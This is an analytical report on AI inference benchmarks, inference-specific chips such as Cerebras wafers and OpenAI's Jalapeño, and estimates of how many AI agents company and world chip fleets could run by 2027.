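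*NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for a GB300 rack at 20 tokens per second, about 20 times as many as for the H200. It reports 3,551 for a server with eight MI355Xs. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) confirms that Nvidia's Blackwell systems led by a wide margin, but its text doesn't include these counts, which appear in charts that the firm updates as new entries arrive.

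Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports about 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for Hopper. Callahan's count of 91,507 for the GB300 is 49% higher, but the ratio between the generations is similar, at 20 in Callahan's report and 24 in Mujtaba's. NVIDIA also states a lead of up to 20 times. The ratio is therefore better supported than Callahan's count.

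Both of Callahan's comparisons give the GB300 an advantage, because Nvidia submitted the configurations for the GB300 and B300, while Artificial Analysis built those for the H200 and MI355X. The testers warn that the latter two systems may have more room for improvement. Callahan's figures support the warning, since they imply about 4,600 agents per megawatt for the H200, more than for the much newer MI355X. Software probably explains much of the 26-fold gap between the GB300 and the MI355X.

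Artificial Analysis's megawatts also cover only the GPU and its memory, leaving out other processors, networking and cooling. Mujtaba's figure of 57.5 agents per GB300 implies about 940 watts per GPU, while Epoch AI estimates 2,090 watts of IT power for a GB200. A megawatt of IT power would therefore support less than half as many agents as the published count.

### Substitute models, ageing software and tuned entries

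OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models, so the benchmarks use open models. SemiAnalysis chose Kimi K3 as a substitute for Anthropic's largest models because it has a similar number of weights. But models of the same size can suit different chips. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, said in a podcast interview that DeepSeek designed its models around Nvidia's Hopper and that they run badly on Google's TPUs, while Anthropic's denser models suit TPUs well (龙玥, *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*). A test with DeepSeek-V4 could therefore undervalue the TPUs in Anthropic's fleet.

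AgentX has a related weakness because it applies the lengths of Claude's answers to other models, which might need more or fewer tokens for the same task. The testers are responding mainly by adding models. SemiAnalysis has published AgentX results for at least five, and Artificial Analysis plans to extend AgentPerf beyond DeepSeek-V4. Testing a wider range of open models makes the rankings more reliable, but it doesn't measure how a company's own model performs on that company's chips.

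Software updates change the results within weeks. Before 21 August 2026, the MI355X matched the B200's performance per dollar on one measure with DeepSeek-V4. Improvements to vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, then put the B200 ahead. Artificial Analysis saw configurations for the same model improve almost daily and calls its results a snapshot. SemiAnalysis therefore keeps rerunning its tests, and began doing so every night with the first version. Its coverage also keeps growing, and by late November it included Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, according to *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026).

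Vendors have a strong incentive to tune their benchmark entries, and buyers may not get the same performance. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* criticises older benchmarks for accepting software built specially for the test. InferenceX mostly uses the public versions and recommended settings that customers would use. It also shows results for vendors' own software, which can be much faster. AMD's ATOM beat a GB300 rack running vLLM on cost for part of the Kimi K3 curve, but Quilici and colleagues say most AI labs don't want to use it in production because it lacks features they need.

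Artificial Analysis accepts vendors' configurations, but runs and checks them itself and publishes who supplied each one. It keeps the test sessions private, so vendors can tune only on a sample, and checks accuracy so that they can't gain speed by making the answers worse. AgentX's sessions are public, so anyone can reproduce a result, but vendors can also prepare for the exact test. SemiAnalysis sees this as partly a benefit, because AgentX has led engineers to contribute more than 70 improvements to widely used serving software.

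Tuned entries may be appropriate for a fleet forecast, because a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on chips can afford to tune its own software. Results from public settings may therefore understate the output it gets from those chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (November 2026) reported three times vLLM's peak output on the same B200s, which put the B200s ahead of every comparable GB300 result on AgentX.

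Storage can matter as much. WEKA and the cloud company Nebius added shared flash storage for caches to a server of eight B300s running 512 coding sessions. Nexithon Technologies reports that output rose 3.7-fold, because without the extra storage 60% of the server's prefill work had repeated earlier calculations. WEKA sells such storage, and the gain would be smaller on a server with enough cache space. Operators can make both improvements on chips they already have, so neither adds to the H100e count.

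## Inference chips built by 2026

Besides improving software, companies can run more agents with the same power or money by using chips designed for inference. Cerebras and Groq make processors that store a model's weights in memory on the processor itself. OpenAI's Jalapeño, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 store the weights in HBM, as GPUs do. The more a chip's design differs from the H100's, the less meaningful a single conversion factor to H100-equivalents becomes. For example, Cerebras's chip is equivalent to about half an H100 in memory capacity but 5,800 H100s in memory bandwidth.

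### Cerebras's wafer-sized chip

Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras uses most of the wafer as one chip. Its WSE-3 covers 46,225 square millimetres and has about 900,000 cores, according to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026). Its SRAM memory sits among the cores, so data travels a very short distance and the chip can read 21,000 TB/s. That equals the bandwidth of about 5,800 H100s, at the 3.6 TB/s Dean assumes for each. But SRAM takes up much more silicon than HBM for the same amount of data, and the chip holds only 44 GB.

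The weights of the model in Dean's forecast fill 5 TB:

5 TB ÷ 44 GB = 114 wafers

Those wafers would have the bandwidth of 665,000 H100s, not far below the 800,000 on which Dean runs 300,000 AI researchers. But after loading the weights, they would have only 16 GB left, less than the 25 GB cache of a single researcher.

Measuring a fleet's capacity by its total bandwidth works for ordinary AI chips because their memory is large relative to their bandwidth. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory, while a WSE-3 takes 2 microseconds. Most of the WSE-3's extra bandwidth makes each copy of a model run faster without making room for more copies. Holding the caches of Dean's 300,000 researchers would take about 170,000 WSE-3s, which would draw roughly 4 GW.

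Much of the bandwidth would also go unused with few users. If each wafer holds a few of the model's layers, a token passes through the wafers in turn, so only one wafer works on it at a time. Reading 5 TB at one wafer's speed takes 0.24 milliseconds. The 113 transfers between wafers add 0.57 milliseconds at 5 microseconds each, the delay that The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives for the WSE-3. A user would therefore get at most about 1,200 tokens per second. Keeping every wafer busy takes at least one request per wafer, and each request needs its own cache, which requires more wafers. With 25 GB caches, it would take about 260 wafers to hold the model and one cache per wafer.

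A deployment this large is too expensive for most uses. Ali and colleagues put the 2024 price of a Cerebras system at $2–3 million, so 114 would have cost $230–340 million. Eight H100 servers can hold the same weights and would have cost $2.4–4.8 million. Cerebras can also stream weights into the wafer from external memory, but the speed then depends on the connection to that memory rather than on the SRAM.

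In August 2026 Cerebras announced the WSE-3T, which has the same 44 GB of memory but twice the bandwidth, 43,200 TB/s. Its CS-4 system puts three of these wafers in a rack. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) attributes the gain to more power and a higher clock speed, and estimates that the cost is about unchanged. ServeTheHome reports Cerebras's claim of ten times as many tokens per watt, which is hard to reconcile with doubling both output and power.

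Cerebras's arithmetic rate is the hardest to convert to H100-equivalents. The company states a rate of 125,000 trillion operations per second for the WSE-3, but this is for 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Dividing it by the H100's sparse 16-bit rate gives 63 H100s. If Cerebras's form of sparsity skips more work than Nvidia's, the WSE-3 is equivalent to fewer than 63 H100s on dense arithmetic.

### What 750 megawatts of wafers supply

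Cerebras's filing for its stock-market listing disclosed an agreement to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of inference capacity. A WSE-3 system draws 23–25 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts would run about 30,000 wafers, or around 15,000 of the newer ones if they draw twice as much. Here is what the 30,000 would be worth:

| Measure | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 16,500 |
| Power (1,450 W per H100) | 517,000 |
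| Arithmetic (16-bit, sparse) | 1.9 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 175 million |

The chips covered by this agreement would have more total bandwidth than the world's entire stock of AI chips in Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, but they would add very little to the memory of OpenAI's fleet.

Cerebras hardware lets OpenAI offer faster responses to customers who will pay for them. In August 2026, OpenAI launched an Ultrafast mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol about 14 times faster on Cerebras hardware, The Next Web reports. In independent tests cited by Ali and colleagues, Artificial Analysis measured around 1,000 tokens per second per user on the WSE-3 for Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion weights. Cerebras advertises that the CS-4 runs at up to 30 times the speed of GPUs, but an operator could narrow the gap by serving fewer users on each GPU.

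Ali and colleagues expect SRAM systems to serve at least five times as many requests per rack as Blackwell when each token must arrive within 10 milliseconds, but less than twice as many when 100 milliseconds is acceptable. They have not tested this, but if they are right, wafers are much better suited to serving customers who are waiting for an answer than to running large numbers of agents in the background.

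The agreement would also amount to only 6–8% of the 10–12 GW that OpenAI might have at the end of 2027. Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip by Doubling Power* (2026) puts Cerebras's data-centre capacity at 600 MW, so Cerebras may need time to deliver the agreed capacity.

### Groq's design and the split between prefill and decode

Groq also keeps weights in SRAM, but spreads them over many small chips. Its compiler sets in advance when each chip will do each operation, so the chips don't have to schedule operations while running. Nvidia paid $20 billion in December 2025 for a licence to the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is working on a top-secret AI inference chip* (March 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI would be one of the resulting product's users.

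That product, the Groq 3 LPX, is a rack of 256 chips. Each chip has 0.5 GB of memory and reads it at about 150 TB/s, so the rack has 128 GB and as much memory bandwidth as 10,700 H100s. Dean's model would need 40 racks for its weights. Even a small model, Llama 3.1 70B, takes 70 GB at 8 bits, which leaves 58 GB for caches. Each agent with 128,000 tokens of text needs a cache of about 20 GB, so a rack on its own could serve only two such agents.

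Nvidia therefore sells the rack as an addition to its Rubin GPUs, which have 288 GB each. The GPUs do prefill, and the Groq chips help with decode. Nvidia claims 35 times as much decode output per megawatt as GPUs with HBM provide. Ali and colleagues, one of whom works at Nvidia, report the figure as an untested vendor claim.

Cerebras has made similar arrangements. Amazon uses Trainium3 for prefill and Cerebras wafers for decode, and says this provides about five times as much fast token capacity in the same space. AMD (2026) announced that its Helios racks and Cerebras's wafers would run as one system, available first through Cerebras's cloud in the second half of 2026.

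Splitting prefill and decode between chips can use hardware more efficiently, because prefill relies mostly on arithmetic and decode on memory bandwidth, and a chip that does both usually leaves one of these idle. Research prototypes that ran the two stages on separate groups of GPUs served 2 to 7 times as many requests within fixed response times. The main drawback is that the cache has to be moved between chips. Moving a 20 GB cache takes 0.4 seconds at 50 GB per second, a typical speed for a fast network link. A decode chip with little memory may also have to drop the cache while the agent waits for a tool, then fetch it again afterwards.

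Buyers of separate hardware must also guess how much of each kind they will need. In the AgentX tests, differences in cache reuse alone could multiply the demand for prefill by 18. An operator with only GPUs can reassign them in software, but SemiAnalysis expects changing the mix of specialised machines would take months of moving and recabling racks.

GPUs can also take over some of the fast inference. TileRT, a program that compiles a model's whole decode stage into one continuously running task, reached 340 tokens per second for a single user on eight B200s. The previous best for the same model in SemiAnalysis's data was 181 tokens per second, on a GB300 rack. TileRT serves only one request at a time on each server, so its total output is low, but Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it for their premium services.

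In a fleet forecast, the capacity of a split system is the number of requests its prefill and decode chips can complete together. If the prefill chips can prepare only half as many requests as the decode chips could answer, half of the decode capacity goes unused, however high its bandwidth.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI designed Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom to do both stages on one chip. It has 216 GB of HBM4, the same generation of memory as Rubin, and reads 15.4 TB/s, so it is worth 4.3 H100s by bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists 3,400 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 1.7 H100e. The 4-bit rate is 13,400 trillion, almost four times the 8-bit rate rather than the usual two times. Converting by total processing performance would therefore give 3.4 H100e from the 4-bit rate, twice the 8-bit result.

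The company published its first results in August 2026, using the version of InferenceX with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. In OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the chip's peak output per kilowatt is 1.5 to 1.9 times that of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. OpenAI divides each chip's output by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by the same ratings recovers the output per chip:

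| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip compared | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Jalapeño, tokens per second per kW | 85,448 | 19,641 | 18,195 |
| Nvidia, tokens per second per kW | 44,960 | 11,781 | 11,862 |
| Jalapeño's output relative to Nvidia's, per kW | 1.90 | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| The same, per chip | 1.11 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The GB300 therefore produces 20–30% more per chip than Jalapeño. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* criticises OpenAI for leading with output per watt, the more flattering measure. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) defend this choice in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, arguing that OpenAI is short of data-centre power, not money or floor space. If money is the tighter limit in 2027, as the spending estimates suggest, output per dollar will matter more.

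A chip's rated power excludes the rest of the system. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* gives total system power per chip as 1,180 watts for Jalapeño and 2,550 watts for the GB300. By these figures, Jalapeño's lead in performance per watt would grow slightly, to 1.8 times for DeepSeek R1 and 1.7 times for Kimi K2.5, although the article reports that the gap narrows. The lead over the GB200 does shrink, from 1.90 to 1.85, using Shan and colleagues' figure of about 160 kilowatts for a system of 128 Jalapeños (1,250 watts per chip) and Epoch AI's 2,090 watts for a GB200. OpenAI also measured Jalapeño's own draw at no more than 550 watts, but a fair comparison using that figure would need a similar measurement for Nvidia's chips.

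Multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding, makes a clearer difference. OpenAI's main comparisons have every chip write one token at a time, but operators of Nvidia's chips commonly use multi-token prediction. When Nvidia's GB300 uses it on DeepSeek R1, the lead of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip falls from 1.7x to 1.5x in peak output per kilowatt and from 3.6x to 2.2x in response time, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Jalapeño did not yet use multi-token prediction. OpenAI expects it to make the chip 3 to 5 times faster for each user at the same efficiency, though it raised the GB300's peak output by only about a tenth.

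Jalapeño's advantage is much larger at high speeds. The GB300's top speed on DeepSeek R1 without multi-token prediction was 169 tokens per second per user, and at that speed its output was only 1% of its peak. Jalapeño produced 104 times as much per kilowatt as the GB300 at the same speed. It reached 700 tokens per second, partly because each group of cores has its own nearby slice of memory and spends less time waiting for data.

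SemiAnalysis's staff watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. The results did not cover AgentX's long coding sessions, which also test how well a system reuses caches. OpenAI also did not include Rubin, the chip Jalapeño will compete with. Shan and colleagues compared the two using Nvidia's July results and found Jalapeño ahead per megawatt and about equal per dollar, even though only Rubin was using multi-token prediction. The software for both chips was at an early stage, so the ranking could easily change.

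ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI decided against separate chips for prefill and decode because the balance between the stages keeps shifting and idle chips still draw power. Jalapeño instead switches off the parts that a stage doesn't need. Shan and colleagues note that separate chips can still be better when demand is large and predictable.

OpenAI plans to start deploying its Jalapeño chip by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most chips arriving late in the year, and give 100 megawatts as the next goal. At 1.18 kilowatts each, that is about 85,000 chips, which would count as 146,000 H100e by arithmetic and 360,000 H100s by bandwidth. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño and did not design it for training, so the company will still need Nvidia's chips.

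### Ironwood, TPU 8i and Trainium3

Google's Ironwood (TPU v7) and Amazon's Trainium3 have about the same ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth as an H100. Ironwood is worth 2.3 H100s by arithmetic and 2.1 by bandwidth, while Trainium3 is worth 1.3 by arithmetic and 1.4 by bandwidth. Their advantage in inference is mostly their lower price.

SemiAnalysis tested Ironwood first on single requests. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) found up to 50% more output per dollar than the B200 and B300 when all three ran Qwen3.5 at 8 bits. In November, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, added AgentX results for four models:

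| Model | Ironwood's output per dollar on AgentX |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Ahead of the GB300 at 8 bits at every speed; level with it or ahead when the GB300 uses 4 bits |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.2–2.7 times the B200, B300 and MI355X at 8 bits; behind Nvidia's chips at 4 bits |
| Kimi K3 | Close to the GB300; 1.15–2.5 times the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |
| Muse Spark Open | Competitive with GPUs, for which Meta designed the model |

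Some of these rankings depend on numerical precision. Ironwood ran Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, while Nvidia's chips can use 4. Whether the faster 4-bit result is better depends on how much accuracy the operator will give up. Nvidia's engineers responded within weeks with their first 4-bit entry for Qwen3.5, but Ironwood still had 1.64 times the GB300's output per dollar over most of the curve. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia could regain a slight lead. These comparisons use the costs that outside customers pay, and Google's own costs are lower.

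Trainium3 did even better in late November. Chen and colleagues found that it produced more output per dollar on AgentX than every chip except Vera Rubin, at every speed on the curve. It was weaker on how long users wait for the first token. They attribute its output per dollar to Amazon's low costs and to the chip's design, which, unlike that of Nvidia's GPUs, lets it reach its full memory bandwidth while moving small pieces of data.

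SemiAnalysis ran these tests on agent workloads, so they are a better basis for a fleet forecast than OpenAI's figures for Jalapeño. But companies also train models on TPUs and Trainium, and chips being used for training are not available to run agents. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses most of the more than one million TPUs it has committed to for training.

Google's next generation has separate chips for training, the TPU 8t, and inference, the TPU 8i. The 8i is already shipping, but it was not among the chips that Chen and colleagues listed on InferenceX in late November. Ironwood's results are a poor guide to the 8i's performance because Google also changed how the chips connect to one another.

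### The share of the 2027 fleet

Judging by announced volumes, chips built only for inference will probably be a small part of the world's fleet in 2027. If Cerebras delivers all 0.75 GW to OpenAI by the end of the year and Jalapeño reaches its 0.1 GW, the two will draw 0.85 GW. That is 1.4% of the 62 GW that Dean forecasts for all AI data centres, and about 7–9% of OpenAI's 10–12 GW. If Jalapeño reached 1 GW, the two would still draw under 3% of the world total. These figures exclude Nvidia's Groq racks, for which Nvidia has not announced a volume.

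The TPU 8i could matter more than all of these. Google's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If they keep growing 2.5-fold a year, about 18 million H100e will ship in 2027. Assuming half of that compute comes from 8i chips, they would make up 7–8% of the 123 million H100e projected to have been sold by then on the current sales trend. Inference-only chips would then make up at most roughly a tenth of the world total. Agents in 2027 will therefore run mainly on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips that can also train models.

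### The imagined chip and the real ones

Dean correctly predicted that a leading AI company would design its own inference chip. As early signs, Dean cited OpenAI's hiring of Google's TPU designers and its plan to design a chip in 2025. OpenAI sent the finished design of its chip, Jalapeño, for manufacture in November 2025. AI helped with the design somewhat earlier than Dean expected. OpenAI says its models helped the team go from initial design to manufacture in nine months, and Shan and colleagues report that using the models shrank the chip's matrix units by 10%.

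The hardware is also close to the forecast. Dean's imagined chip has 60 H100-sized dies with six stacks of HBM each, and Jalapeño has one die of about that size with six stacks. Sixty Jalapeños would have 103 H100e, 924 TB/s of bandwidth and 13 TB of memory, while Dean's chip would have 100 H100e, 720 TB/s and 17.8 TB. Both have at least twice as much bandwidth per H100e as the H100, so Dean's switch to bandwidth units is reasonable for a fleet of Jalapeños, but not for a fleet of Nvidia GPUs.

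Sixty separate chips still have to exchange data over a network. Each Jalapeño can send 600 gigabytes per second to chips in its own group of 128 and 200 to chips in other groups. Matching the four imagined chips that share one set of weights in early 2027 would take about 190 Jalapeños, which is more than one group holds, so some traffic would have to use the slower links between groups.

Dean's forecast seems to expect too many chips too soon. It has 4,000 of the imagined chips in use in the first quarter of 2027 and 10,000 in the fourth. Jalapeños drawing 100 megawatts would match the total bandwidth of only 1,800 imagined chips, and OpenAI will probably not have that many Jalapeños until well into 2027. Matching the bandwidth of 10,000 imagined chips would take 470,000 Jalapeños and about 550 megawatts.

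The table compares the chips with the H100 by arithmetic and bandwidth, and with the GB300 by output. The bandwidth column uses Dean's figure of 3.6 TB/s.

| Chip | H100e | H100s by bandwidth | Number needed to hold 5 TB | Output compared with the GB300 | Also trains models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 18 | 1 | Yes |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 63 (16-bit, sparse) | 5,800 | 114 | No comparable figure | Not in these uses |
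| Cerebras WSE-3T | 126 (16-bit, sparse) | 12,000 | 114 | No comparable figure | Not in these uses |
| Groq 3 LPX rack | No figure | 10,700 | 40 | No direct figure; Nvidia claims 35 times per megawatt over HBM GPUs | No |
| Jalapeño | 1.7 | 4.3 | 24 | 1.5–1.7 times per kilowatt (OpenAI's figures) | No |
| Ironwood | 2.3 | 2.1 | 27 | Per dollar, from behind to 1.6 times, depending on model and precision | Yes |
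| Trainium3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 35 | Ahead per dollar | Yes |
| Dean's imagined chip | 100 | 200 | 1 | Not built | No |

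## How many AI agents a fleet can run

To get from a fleet's size to a number of working agents, a forecaster needs the share of the fleet that runs trained models and the number of agents each megawatt can serve with a given model at a given speed:

agents running at once = megawatts × share used for inference × agents per megawatt

A second step estimates how much work those agents do:

tasks per day = agents × tokens each agent writes per day ÷ tokens per task

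Without a benchmark, the forecaster has to start from the chips' arithmetic instead:

tokens per second = H100e used for inference × 1,979 trillion × utilisation ÷ operations per token

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak rate that chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI has assumed 5–30% for inference. A measured rate such as AgentPerf's agents per megawatt already includes the shortfall from peak, so applying a utilisation factor to it would count that shortfall twice.

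### OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025

OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half of its compute that year for inference. The AgentPerf counts from Callahan are 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and, by division, about 4,575 for the H200:

1,900 megawatts × 50% = 950 megawatts

950 × 4,575 = 4.3 million agents, if every chip were an H200

950 × 91,507 = 87 million agents, if every chip were a GB300

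The true number lies between these because OpenAI had both generations, each using about half of its electricity. But it is not simply halfway, because AgentPerf's megawatts leave out equipment that OpenAI's 1.9 GW most likely includes. The test counts only about 940 of the 2,090 watts that a Blackwell GPU needs, so the Blackwell rate falls to about 41,000 agents per megawatt. If an H200 draws its full 700 watts, the same correction lowers the Hopper rate to about 2,200:

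482 megawatts of Hopper × 2,200 = 1.1 million agents

468 megawatts of Blackwell × 41,000 = 19 million agents

The total is about 20 million, or 13 million with the lower counts that Mujtaba reported. Both figures are probably a little high, because many of OpenAI's chips were H100s and GB200s, which have less memory than the chips in the test.

Both rates are for agents running DeepSeek-V4. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, but a model larger than DeepSeek-V4 would lower both rates, because its weights take up more memory and take longer to read. The H200's rate would fall more. By NVIDIA's figures, the GB300's lead per megawatt is about five times as large with the larger Kimi K3 as with DeepSeek-V4. If switching to Kimi K3 halved the number of agents on a GB300, it would cut the number on an H200 by about 90%.

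In Epoch AI's estimates, the number of agents a fleet can run varies widely with the model. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek-V4. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives 33 to 171 million for the most capable proprietary models on the same hardware, which is 11 to 58 times fewer. Dividing OpenAI's 13 to 20 million agents by those ratios gives 0.2 to 1.8 million agents on such proprietary models.

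The number of agents a fleet can run depends about as much on the length of the text they process as on the model they use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the total output of all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 falls 12-fold when inputs grow from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens. This estimate assumes that the chips process every input from scratch, so the fall would be smaller for agents that reuse their caches. AgentPerf's requests average 27,000 tokens, near the low end of that range.

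AgentPerf also keeps its agents unusually busy. After each tool call, the software pauses for a median of about one second and never more than five, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. A real agent may wait minutes for a test suite to finish, or overnight for a person to reply. It needs no computation while it waits, so a fleet can keep many more sessions open than it can run at once if it can store their caches.

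### The same calculation for 2027

The estimate for the end of 2027 requires guessing which chips OpenAI will have as well as how much power. It uses 10 GW, the lower of the two cases considered for OpenAI's own forecast. It assumes that all the capacity added in 2026 is Blackwell, and that the capacity added in 2027 is half Blackwell and half Rubin. It still assumes that half of the fleet does inference.

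No one has published an AgentPerf result for Rubin, so the calculation assumes that Rubin runs three times as many agents per megawatt as Blackwell. The assumption is based on a Rubin having 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of a GB300 and 3.5 times the arithmetic throughput.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.9 GW | 10 GW |
| Share used for inference | 50% | 50% |
| Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, by power | 51%, 49%, 0% | 10%, 68%, 22% |
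| Agents per megawatt, Hopper | 1,300–2,200 | 1,300–2,200 |
| Agents per megawatt, Blackwell | 27,500–41,000 | 27,500–41,000 |
| Agents per megawatt, Rubin | – | 82,500–123,000 |
| Agents on DeepSeek-V4 | 13–20 million | 190–280 million |
| Agents on a top proprietary model of 2026 | 0.2–1.8 million | 3–25 million |

The number of agents grows about 14-fold while power grows about fivefold, mainly because Hopper shrinks from half of the fleet to a tenth.

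Rubin could run more agents than this. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin handles more than 10 times as much agentic work per watt as the previous generation. At 10 times Blackwell's rate, the 2027 fleet could run 400 to 600 million agents on DeepSeek-V4. But Nvidia's largest leads come at speeds above the 20 tokens per second assumed here, so a factor of three is a safer assumption.

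Li and Bye's estimate of 33 to 171 million agents worldwide gives a similar answer. If OpenAI has 17 million of the world's 100 million H100e and uses half of them for inference, its share is about 3 to 15 million agents.

The last row of the table assumes the model stays the same, but companies will change models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, so by late 2027 the same chips could run many more agents as good as the best of 2026. Companies will use some of that gain to run better models instead of more agents.

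Research agents would get only part of this capacity. At the 6% share in Dean's forecast, OpenAI's 10 GW would run 0.4 to 3 million of them. Dean's figure of 600,000 copies at the end of 2027 is within that range, but each copy writes 430 tokens per second instead of the 20 assumed here. Their total output is at least four times what this calculation allows, so the forecast depends on future models needing less compute per token.

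### What counts as a worker

An agent that runs all day may do more or less work than one employee. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* tried to estimate how the two compare for September 2025. It starts from about 480,000 H100e for inference, 44% of OpenAI's estimated fleet, which could do about 10²⁵ operations a day after allowing for utilisation. If GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, gives 20 trillion. Epoch AI combines the two into a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

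It then converts tokens into workers in two ways. People think at about 380 words per minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 = about 80 million workers

But a token from GPT-5 may accomplish less than a token's worth of human thought. On software tasks that take a person an hour, in tests by METR, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. A working day then takes 0.8 to 8 million:

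19 trillion ÷ 8 million = 2.4 million workers

19 trillion ÷ 0.8 million = 24 million workers

The combined estimate is 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They count as workers only on tasks that the AI can already do, and Epoch AI does not suggest that they could replace 7 million employees.

An older method divides a fleet's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger. The brain method gives a low number because GPT-5 uses far fewer operations to produce text than a brain would use to think it.

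In an earlier Cold Takes post, *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates the number of copies from the computing power used for training instead of a company's inference budget. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so he concludes that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google.

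The number of copies that can run depends on how much compute the training run used. A copy that needs 10¹⁵ operations per second uses 3 × 10²² operations in a year, so running 300 million copies for a year would take about 10³¹. Dean assumes a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations for the model of early 2027, and that much compute would run only about 630,000 copies for a year. The number is lower still for models that reason at length before answering, because they use more tokens per task. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore holds only for a human-level AI that takes a very large amount of compute to train and little to run.

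*Counting AGIs* collects similar estimates. According to one, the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing 10 words per second. In another, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the clusters of about 2027 to run millions of instances of a powerful model at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million such instances would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people.

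| Estimate | Hardware | What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by tokens | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | A person's eight-hour day | 7 million |
| Epoch AI, by brain arithmetic | The same | 10¹⁵ operations per second | 100,000 |
| Cold Takes | Compute that trained the first human-level AI | A copy running for a year | Several hundred million |
| *Counting AGIs*, for GPT-4 | Chips that trained GPT-4 | A copy writing 10 words per second | 300,000 |
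| Dean | 6% of the leading company's chips, late 2027 | A copy thinking 50 times as fast as a person | 1 million |
| Li and Bye, top models | All AI chips made in 2025–2027 | A session running nonstop | 33–171 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek-V4 | The same | A session running nonstop | 1.9 billion |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from how much hardware they count, which ranges from part of one company's fleet to three years of world production. Much of the rest comes from how they define a worker. An agent writing 20 tokens per second produces 1.7 million tokens a day, which is equivalent to 7 workers by Epoch AI's thinking-speed method but 0.2 to 2 workers by the METR tasks.

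Li and Bye convert agents into full-time employees by hours worked. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so they count it as 4.2 employees and convert 33 to 171 million agents into 140 to 700 million employees. This doesn't account for how much an agent gets done in an hour. At 20 tokens per second, GPT-5 would take 1.4 to 14 hours to write the tokens it used on METR's one-hour tasks. By that measure, the conversion is too high for agents at the slowest service level, though it could be too low for faster or more efficient ones.

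### Token volumes and signs of a shortage

Actual use is easier to measure in tokens than in workers. Google reported processing 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025 and 1.2 billion a second, or about 3.2 quadrillion a month, by May 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* cites an estimate from the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second.

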